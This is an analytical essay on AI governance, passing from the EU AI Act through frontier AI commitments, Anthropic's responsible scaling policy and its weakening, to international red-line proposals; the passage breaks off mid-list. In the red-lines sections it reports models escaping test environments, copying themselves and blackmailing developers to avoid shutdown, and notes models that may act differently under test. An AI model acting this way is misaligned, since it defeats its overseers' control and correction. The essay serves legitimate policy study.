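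The EU's AI Act is the most favourable case for AI ethics principles. In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which listed seven requirements, starting with "human agency and oversight". The Commission proposed the Act two years later, and it became law in 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, cover several of the same subjects as the guidelines, including data governance, transparency, robustness and human oversight.

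The evidence that the expert group's guidelines influenced the Act goes beyond timing. In explaining its proposal, the Commission said it had derived the minimum requirements from those guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The Act's preamble also lists the seven principles.

The law also turned one vague principle into duties that an inspector could check. Article 14 requires providers to build each high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it safely. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For a large company, fines for breaches can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, providers assess most high-risk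 systems themselves, and these duties did not yet apply in late 2026.

Even without the guidelines, the EU would quite likely have passed some AI law, with different headings and perhaps a year or two later. EU data protection law had already given people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions in 2016, and von der Leyen had promised AI legislation before taking office in 2019. The Act borrowed its general structure from older product safety rules.

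The guidelines were also weaker than the law on prohibited uses. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, wrote in 2019 that he had helped draft a list of uses that Europe should never permit, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state, and that pressure from industry representatives had reduced these prohibitions to "critical concerns". The Act bans some forms of social scoring, so legislators restored part of what the expert group had removed.

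This case therefore supports the reply reasonably well, at least its claim that principles can supply a law's subjects and some of its wording. The reply is consistent with Mittelstadt's argument that principles alone were insufficient, and the Act added the inspectors and penalties he had found missing. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so this success does not extend to autonomous weapons.

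## 2023: "frontier AI" and "responsible scaling"

The ethics principles of the 2010s applied to almost every kind of AI. In 2023, companies and governments began writing principles for a much smaller group of systems, which they called "frontier AI". One of these principles, "responsible scaling", was unusual because it came with conditions under which a company would stop.

Two definitions of frontier AI are in common use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) takes one from a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, which covers highly capable AI that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The 2024 summit in Seoul used the other, which covers general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

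The definitions classify models differently as they age. A model that could help somebody make a weapon in 2024 can still do so in 2026, but under the comparative definition it is no longer a frontier model. A company two years behind the leaders could therefore release a model as dangerous as those that prompted the rules without being subject to them.

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises about frontier AI, eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models, defined as models more powerful than anything already released. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best, according to a 2025 audit by Wang, Huang and colleagues,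 *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The new scope brought in companies well behind the leaders.

The companies promised to have people attack their models before release to find weaknesses, to share safety information, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and could let a thief run it. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, publish reports, research social risks, and work on society's greatest challenges. But they did not say what they would do if a test went badly.

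### The logic of a scaling policy

ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, supplied this missing step. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explained the general idea. "Scaling" here means making AI systems more capable by any method, not only by using more computing power.

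The policy works through a chain of conditions:

1. The developer tests its model for a particular dangerous capability.
2. It compares the result with a threshold that it set in advance.
3. If the model is past the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place.
4. If a safeguard is missing, the developer pauses until it has one.

METR's example was a model that could help people make biological weapons. Its developer would need restrictions reliable enough that no user could get this help, and security good enough that no one could steal the weights. Without the restrictions, the developer could not deploy the model, even to its own staff. Without the security, it would have to stop developing models with such capabilities and protect the weights as well as it could.

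METR hoped to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Both could accept the same policy, since the first group expected its tests to trigger a pause and the second expected them not to. The two groups disagreed about the facts, not about what the words meant, so this wasn't strategic ambiguity. But the approach only works if the tests are good enough to settle the disagreement, and METR acknowledged that the science of such tests was very new.

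Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for dangerous organisms. Level 2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous capabilities that were not yet useful in practice, and Anthropic put its own models there. Level 3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic left level 4 for later, but promised to write that level's safeguards before its models reached level 3. According to Anthropic, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities grew faster than the company's ability to comply.

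### One threshold, step by step

The policy has changed a lot since then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, in effect since 8 July 2026, still has thresholds, but crossing one has fewer fixed consequences. One threshold concerns AI systems that automate research, especially AI research. Anthropic wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, because the other dangers in the policy could then develop very quickly.

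Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress accelerated dramatically, which it would judge as follows:

1. Anthropic sets a baseline. In its own illustration, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a year, so "effective" scale grows ninefold.
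2. It checks whether progress has doubled, or is about to. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so growth has to reach 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. A year of 27-fold growth would amount to one and a half normal years and would fall short.
3. It makes the comparison twice, once with the rate it would have expected and once with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, in both cases without significant help from AI.
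4. It asks about the cause. The threshold is crossed only if automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Under the July revision, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools kept growth at ninefold a year when it would otherwise have slowed to threefold. The tools would have doubled the pace of progress, but the overall pace would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that the slowdown from other causes might continue to offset the help from AI. This is defensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it means that AI could be doing a large share of the research before any safeguard is due. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026 and admits that it has been difficult to put into practice.

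If the threshold is crossed, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that even users backed by a major state could not cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing the model, that malicious insiders could not do so either, and that the model has not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally. Its own separate plan includes keeping logs of all critical AI development, using AI to search them for threats, and publishing a risk report that at least one outside expert has reviewed.

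Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, and it waits until it can make the strong argument or no longer has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it waits until its own safeguards are as good. Neither applies if several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless, which is arguably the most likely situation. Anthropic would then only "strongly consider" a pause, though it could still choose one.

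### From company policy to summit text

The phrase "responsible scaling" reached the British government almost immediately. By late September 2023, METR could cite a speech by Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, that discussed it. The government was preparing a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November and encouraged frontier companies to publish their safety policies beforehand, according to its paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The paper's section on *Responsible capability scaling* called it an "emerging framework" for deciding whether and how to develop and deploy AI, with internal accountability and external verification. British officials very likely took the idea from METR and Anthropic, given the near-identical wording.

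The governments at Bletchley did not adopt the phrase. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, gave its developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities. China and the United States both signed, which would have been much harder if the text had required either of them to stop anything.

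Four leading developers also agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had reportedly not given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, again used if-then logic. Each company agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk from a model and to publish a framework explaining how it would stay below them. DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024) quotes the key promise, "not to develop or deploy a model at all" if the company cannot manage severe risks. The signatories included Zhipu AI, a Chinese company now called Z.ai. Ten countries and the EU, but not China, issued a separate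 declaration, and a wider group of governments agreed to work on shared risk thresholds.

| Text | Who promised or asked | What it asked for | If a model is too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, from July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | Testing, security, information sharing and public reports | Not specified |
| UK paper on emerging processes, October 2023 | The UK government, addressing frontier companies | Published safety policies, including responsible capability scaling | Each company's policy should cover this |
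| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperation between governments and openness from developers | Not specified |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 organisations | A published framework with thresholds, by the Paris summit of February 2025 | The company does not develop or deploy it |

The Seoul commitments come closest to an operational commitment because they name the companies, an action and a deadline for the frameworks. But each company sets its own threshold, and nobody is assigned to check whether a model has crossed it.

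### Why rivals might copy

Anthropic hoped its scaling policy would start a "race to the top" instead of a race to the bottom, in which each company drops safeguards to keep up with its least careful rival. It argued in 2023 that a company that has to pause until it solves a safety problem gains a commercial reason to solve it, and that if all the leading companies adopted the same rule, they would compete to solve such problems first. Anthropic (2026) says it also hoped these policies would become industry standards or influence laws.

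The first rival still needs a reason to copy the policy. Once one company has published a policy, customers, employees and officials can compare other companies with it, and a rival can't plausibly call a safeguard unaffordable if a competitor already uses it. These pressures are probably much weaker than the pressure to release a better model.

Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", and that some companies built filters like its own against biological weapons. "Within a few months" describes OpenAI's framework, which appeared in December 2023, better than Google DeepMind's, which appeared on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. METR had been consulting with several parties, and the British government had asked all the leading companies for their policies. Rivals would quite possibly have written something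 similar without Anthropic's example, though perhaps later and with less emphasis on pausing.

Cost may explain where the race to the top worked. Anthropic says it could implement its level 3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, so rivals could copy them without sacrificing much. It doubts that any company could implement the safeguards for higher levels alone. Once a safeguard is expensive enough, developers are in something like the second game described earlier, where each does better by racing even if the other paces, and setting an example no longer changes a rival's incentives.

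### What the companies delivered

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories, using what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76 per cent and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest, at 13, and the average was about 53. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case signing may have changed little.

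The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The audit gives the average as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only 17 matches its company scores. The next weakest area was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, at 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, and no company got credit for helping citizens understand AI. By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models.

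These scores measure published evidence, not conduct. A company might protect its weights well and have good reasons not to describe how, and the signatories promised disclosure only in the commitment on public reporting. Some high scores also mean little. Labelling of AI-generated images and sound scored 92 per cent, but half the companies received full marks automatically because they made no models that produced either. Some commitments were so vague that the researchers had to decide what would count. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it had partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

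The Seoul promise is easier to check because it requires signatories to produce a framework document by a set date. By February 2025, 20 organisations had signed, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) assessed frameworks from 12 developers and found their commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to establish whether it had kept its commitments. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54 per cent.

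The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gives a narrower but more recent count. Of the nine leading companies it covers, seven had signed at Seoul, and five of those had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Z.ai and Mistral had signed but had not published frameworks more than a year after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed.

The Index also grades the companies. Seven experts considered 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-. The other three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed. Grades were lowest for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival. No company did better than a D+ in that area. For safety frameworks, the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The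 reviewers complained that thresholds were rarely quantitative and that OpenAI's leaders could overrule their safety advisers.

The grades are opinions, and the reviewers could weight the indicators within each area as they wished. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. This matters less for the Index's factual findings, one of which was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

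### How Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic had been loosening the details of its policy for some time. When it reviewed the policy's first year, it found four small failures, including finishing a set of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and extended the testing interval to six months. In October 2024, it also replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the thresholds. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, it dropped the requirement that level 3 security stop theft by sophisticated insiders.

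Anthropic had reasons for each of these changes, and some were sensible, since a rushed test can be worse than a late one. But precise promises make breaches easier to notice. Nobody would have noticed a three-day delay if the policy had called for "regular" testing, so a company that wants to avoid visible breaches has an incentive to write vaguely.

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went much further. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The new version replaced this commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, a plan for Anthropic alone, and promises to delay that depend on competitors.

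Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- Its tests had not settled whether models were past the thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- Governments had not acted. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would lead to rules for everyone, but US policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
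- A single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, the world could become less safe because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of regulation.

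Critics saw Anthropic's change to its policy as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. He reported that some outsiders now thought no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. A participant in an online discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never presented the policy as depending on what other companies did, and called the change "massive". One of the Index's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

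The old promise left some room for exceptions. METR had suggested in 2023 that developers include an exception for cases where rivals raced ahead, and from October 2024 Anthropic said in a footnote to its policy that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. But to use METR's exception, a developer would first have to exhaust other ways of reducing the danger, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

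The main change is the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic would stop unless it invoked an exception. Under the new one, it continues unless it has strong evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. If every developer adopted this rule and none knew what the others were doing internally, all of them could continue without breaking a promise. The Index found a similar weakness at OpenAI, whose updated framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

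The rewrite did strengthen oversight. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the report relies heavily on the argument that competitors are dangerous anyway, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve it. Anthropic must also get an outside review if the trust requests one, or if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version of the report omits important information. Outsiders can now see more of Anthropic's reasoning, but they have fewer firm commitments to hold it to.

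### What became law

By this time, legislators had written parts of these policies into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. According to the Future of Life Institute, the term includes a theft of model weights that leads to injury or death. It also includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for similar reports. In both states, developers have 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

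In the EU, providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and keep the records for at least five years. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign but must still comply with the Act.

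Anthropic regards these rules as a success for its policy, and has a reasonable case. The rules require a kind of document that AI companies did not publish before September 2023. Officials in California and Brussels might have required some form of risk management anyway, but they would probably have had to invent the format.

The promise to pause has mostly not become law. California lets each company choose its thresholds and what to do when a model crosses them. A developer that weakens its framework therefore also weakens the duty the state can enforce, although it must publish and justify the change. The EU code goes further, because a signatory may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. But the signatory judges this by criteria it wrote itself, so the strength of the rule depends largely on how willing the EU's AI Office is to challenge those criteria.

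### Dong Ting's charge

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that "responsible scaling" and similar phrases also serve American industrial policy. She says they protect chosen companies, control access to markets, and make export controls look respectable. Her main example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic initially gave only to selected institutions because of the risk. Dong says that American institutions wrote most of the standards for judging such models, and that access follows geopolitical camps more closely than safety records.

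Some evidence supports her. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to order the suspension of Fable 5, a related Anthropic model with more safeguards, within days of its public release. This makes it harder to separate decisions about safety from decisions about which countries may use American technology. The complaint also comes from outside China. Mistral told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" was itself a risk.

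The best reply is that a scaling policy restricts the company that adopts it. Anthropic bore the costs of its own safeguards, and the order against Fable 5 stopped an American company from selling its product, which is hard to reconcile with protecting it. The Seoul commitments were open to Chinese companies, and Z.ai signed them. The Index gave failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe, and called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". Anthropic's current policy also allows for cooperation with foreign rivals, since developers under a credible shared safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights.

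This reply works better for "responsible scaling" than for the decisions that governments and companies make in its name. Even if a policy treats all nationalities alike, officials can use the risks it describes to justify excluding a competitor. The Index's grades don't settle the matter. All three Chinese companies scored below the top four, which are American, and lost marks partly for not publishing a type of document that American organisations had devised.

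Dong accepts that frontier models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks, and her remedy is close to METR's original proposal. She wants third parties to run replicable tests before release, and scientists from China, the US and elsewhere to agree on what to test. Such tests could also help check her accusation about access. If an American and a Chinese hospital met the same published security standard but only the American one could use a restricted model, safety alone would not explain the difference.

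## From 2024: "red lines" in international appeals and in a US defence contract

Under the scaling policies of 2023, each company chose its own limits. From 2024, scientists and campaigners asked governments to set some limits for everyone, which they called red lines. A red line is a behaviour, capability or use of AI that must never be permitted. A threshold is a measurable level of capability or risk that triggers a stated action, though people in this debate often use the two words interchangeably. In 2026, Anthropic refused to give up two red lines of its own in a contract with the US military, which had far more immediate consequences than any international appeal.

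### Why a line can hold where a scale slips

Schelling thought that enemies who cannot negotiate are most likely to respect limits that differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. His example was poison gas, which the main armies in Europe did not use against each other in the Second World War. A limit of "no gas" avoided the questions that "some gas" would have raised about how much, where and against whom, which each side could have answered in its own favour.

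Suppose two armies had instead tacitly settled on a limit of 100 gas shells a day. If one fired 105, the other could not tell whether this was a miscount, a new limit or the end of all restraint, and 105 would be no more likely to be the stopping point than 110. With a limit of zero, the first shell is an unmistakable breach and neither side can expect the other to stop at some higher number, so both have a reason not to fire it. Schelling argued similarly about nuclear weapons. A small nuclear bomb may do less damage than a large conventional raid, but everyone recognises the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, which is enough to make it a useful limit.

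Some limits on AI also mark a difference in kind. A computer either has the authority to launch a nuclear missile or it doesn't. Most dangerous abilities come in degrees, so somebody has to pick a number, but a round number can still work as a focal point. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, although models don't change in any particular way at that figure.

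A drawback of a red line is that it seems to permit everything just short of it. A company that promises never to release a model above some level of danger has also told its engineers how close to that level they can go.

### Experiments with a hidden danger point

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how groups behave near a danger point in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Students in groups of ten could each buy up to 20 chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each, and every chip paid 5 cents to each group member. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that the number was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Players could announce their intentions beforehand, but the announcements were not binding.

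If a group knows the danger point and is on course for exactly 150 chips, a player who holds back a €1 chip loses €15. Everyone therefore has a reason to contribute if the others do, as in the first of the two games described earlier. With the wide range, the same chip reduces the risk of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the player who buys it, or 20 cents with the direct payment, so the player loses by buying it whatever the others do. But the chip is worth €2 to the ten members together, twice its cost, so the uncertainty turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

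The students behaved much as predicted. Most groups that knew the danger point avoided the loss. Groups with the wide range almost always failed, generally bought fewer than 100 chips, and gave less than they had announced. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg tried narrower ranges and found that behaviour changed sharply at a certain width. The payoffs may explain this. A €1 chip is worth €1.55 to its buyer if the range is 10 chips wide but only €0.80 if it is 20 wide, and the break-even width is about 16. Knowing a little more may therefore achieve nothing until the range is narrow enough.

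AI developers are like the groups with the wide range, since nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to cause a catastrophe. Agreeing on a red line does not reduce this uncertainty. The diplomats could agree on 150 when the real danger is at 120. The experiment also had no equivalent of a single developer who could harm everyone, or of the profits from going further.

The result can also be applied more hopefully, because governments can choose where a penalty applies even though they don't control where the danger lies. If a developer reliably lost access to major markets for crossing a published line, it would face a known threshold despite the uncertainty about the underlying danger. This only works if somebody can detect a crossing and is willing to impose the penalty, whereas detection and penalty were automatic in the laboratory.

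### The Beijing statement

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Participants included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed five lines:

1. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless a human explicitly approves and helps. The ban extends to building new systems that are at least roughly as capable.
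2. No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
3. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross the other lines.

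The fifth line protects the rest, because a safety test means little if the model can hide what it can do.

The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, while the one on power forbids conduct. A model that could rob a bank's computers would cross the cyberattack line even if it never robbed one. On this reading, AI companies had probably crossed that line by the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). But the scientists had not said who would declare a line crossed, and they had no power to enforce the lines.

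They also wanted to shift the usual burden of proof from regulators to developers, who would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that a model would not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 article on the OECD's AI policy website, compares this to nuclear power, where an operator must prove that the chance of failure is extremely low before starting a reactor. It concludes that developers of current language models "probably" could not provide such proof.

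Together, the five lines and this burden of proof would therefore amount to a moratorium on the most capable models. Supporters accept this because they think the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, not on what developers can achieve. A critic could answer that reactor engineers have failure rates for pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data for the parts of a language model, so the rule requires evidence that does not exist. The disagreement is mostly about how likely a catastrophe is if development continues without such evidence.

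The scientists did suggest a penalty. Countries would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard.

Finally, the scientists called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Many of the same people had asked for this share in October 2023. It is the only number in the statement, but the scientists did not specify what counts as safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could plausibly count much of its ordinary product work. The scientists also set no deadline and named nobody to check the accounts.

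### What it takes to test for self-replication

The OECD website article recommends making a line testable by describing one case that is clearly acceptable and another that is clearly not, and then narrowing the gap between them. Its authors think this is hard for power seeking, since a model that asks for more computing power may just be trying to finish its task. They expect self-replication to be easier because it involves identifiable actions. Even so, a tester would have to settle at least the following:

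| Question | Reading that few systems would breach | Reading that many would breach |
|---|---|---|
| What is a copy? | The same model, running independently | Any system of similar ability, including a temporary helper |
| Where does it run? | On a computer its developer cannot switch off | On the same machine |
| What counts as approval? | A general instruction to do a task | Separate permission for each copy |
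| How much help do testers give? | None, so the model has to find money, a computer and its own files | They supply the files and passwords |
| How often must it succeed? | In most attempts | Once |

These choices can reverse the result. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already passed the self-replication red line. They had given two freely downloadable models the software to operate a computer that already held the models' files. Meta's model produced a working copy of itself in five out of ten trials, and Alibaba's did so in nine. A few months later, the UK's AI Security Institute tested stronger models on the separate steps of escaping into the world, such as buying computing power and getting hold of their own files. It found that the models could do many of the steps but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. Both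 teams could be right, because the institute tested whether models could obtain the files and computing power that the Fudan team had supplied.

It is also unclear what counts as approval. Programming tools already start extra copies of a model to work on parts of a task. A user who types "fix this bug" has approved the task but has probably not thought about copies. The Beijing scientists required human assistance as well as approval, so on a literal reading a model that copied itself with permission but without help would still cross the red line.

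The burden of proof determines how much testing is enough. If a model fails to replicate in 20 trials, its success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, since a model with that rate would fail all 20 about 5 per cent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a success. Even then, regulators would learn little about a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

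An operational version of the line might therefore read as follows:

> Before release, Institute Y will run the model 3,000 times for 48 hours each, with internet access and a small budget but without its own files. If a working copy ever runs on a computer outside the test account, Company X will not release the model.

This is less stirring than the original, and people who all support the original could easily disagree about the 48 hours.

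### From the Seoul pledge to the Global Call

Governments first promised to work on shared limits at the Seoul summit, where 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on 22 May 2024, the day after companies accepted their own commitments. The signatories promised to identify risk thresholds that frontier AI must not cross without effective safeguards, according to the article on the OECD website. They hoped to discuss proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and the US and UK did not sign it. By September 2026, campaigners were still asking governments to open negotiations on shared limits. The ministers had named an action and a rough date, but nobody was responsible for pointing out a missed deadline.

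Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, tried to revive the idea at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urged governments to agree on operational red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations eventually signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

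Signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton; the Chinese developer Z.ai; and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. This creates some common knowledge, since each of them can see that the others support red lines in principle. But signing was not binding. Pachocki did not promise that OpenAI would do anything, and the politicians the organisers advertise are *former* heads of state and ministers.

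The organisers proposed a route to an agreement. Countries could endorse some initial lines at the February 2026 summit in India, define them further at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July, and by December either start a UN resolution or issue a ministerial statement launching treaty negotiations. In their own account of progress, the organisers list six workshops in five countries and meetings with diplomats from over twenty, but no government that endorsed a particular line as a result.

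### A call for red lines that draws none

The Global Call is open to the obvious objection that it does not contain any red lines. Its website gives ten examples, such as bans on AI in nuclear launch decisions and on systems that nobody can immediately shut down, but the organisers say the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". They reply that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions together. They add that the same six areas of risk came up independently at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety.

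Part of this reply is convincing. Governments are more likely to keep to limits they have negotiated themselves, and the Call would have lost many of its signatures if it had included a definition written by two nonprofits. A government could also reject the nonprofits' wording on self-replication and use that as a reason to ignore everything else. The Call is a good example of a "coalition magnet", Béland and Cox's term.

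But leaving the lines unspecified also gives up most of what makes a red line useful. Schelling's students could meet because they all thought of Grand Central. Agreeing that they should meet somewhere would not have been enough. Campaigners against landmines asked from the beginning for a ban on a particular weapon, so everyone could tell which governments opposed it. A government can support "red lines" without revealing which ones it would accept. The agreement at the workshops is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same campaign convened them and because the six areas of risk are topics on which lines could be drawn, not the lines themselves.

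The organisers also sometimes overstate existing agreement. They say the US and China have already agreed to ban delegating nuclear launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI, but Biden and Xi's statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The demand becomes narrower

On 7 September 2026, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, asked the Human Rights Council why so little was happening on AI governance when everyone accepted the need for it. He called AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. This is more specific than anything in the Global Call itself. As Stanciuc points out, both kinds of behaviour had already occurred, the blackmail during developers' own evaluations, which means that companies had already crossed the line Türk described.

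He called for independent verification and planned to write to AI companies himself, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’ as nations compete* (2026). He addressed countries in the AI supply chain as well as those that host developers. Including the supply-chain countries was shrewd, because some of them make the advanced chips that developers need, or the machines that make those chips.

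CeSIA, The Future Society and a third group, AI Safety Connect, narrowed their own demand on 24 September. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". They argued that institutions need time to deal with every other risk, and that AI which improves itself would leave them even less. Companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits on it, so the groups wanted governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that outsiders verify. They also asked for three supporting measures:

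- clear liability, and an independent authority that can make developers prove their systems are safe, including systems used only inside the company;
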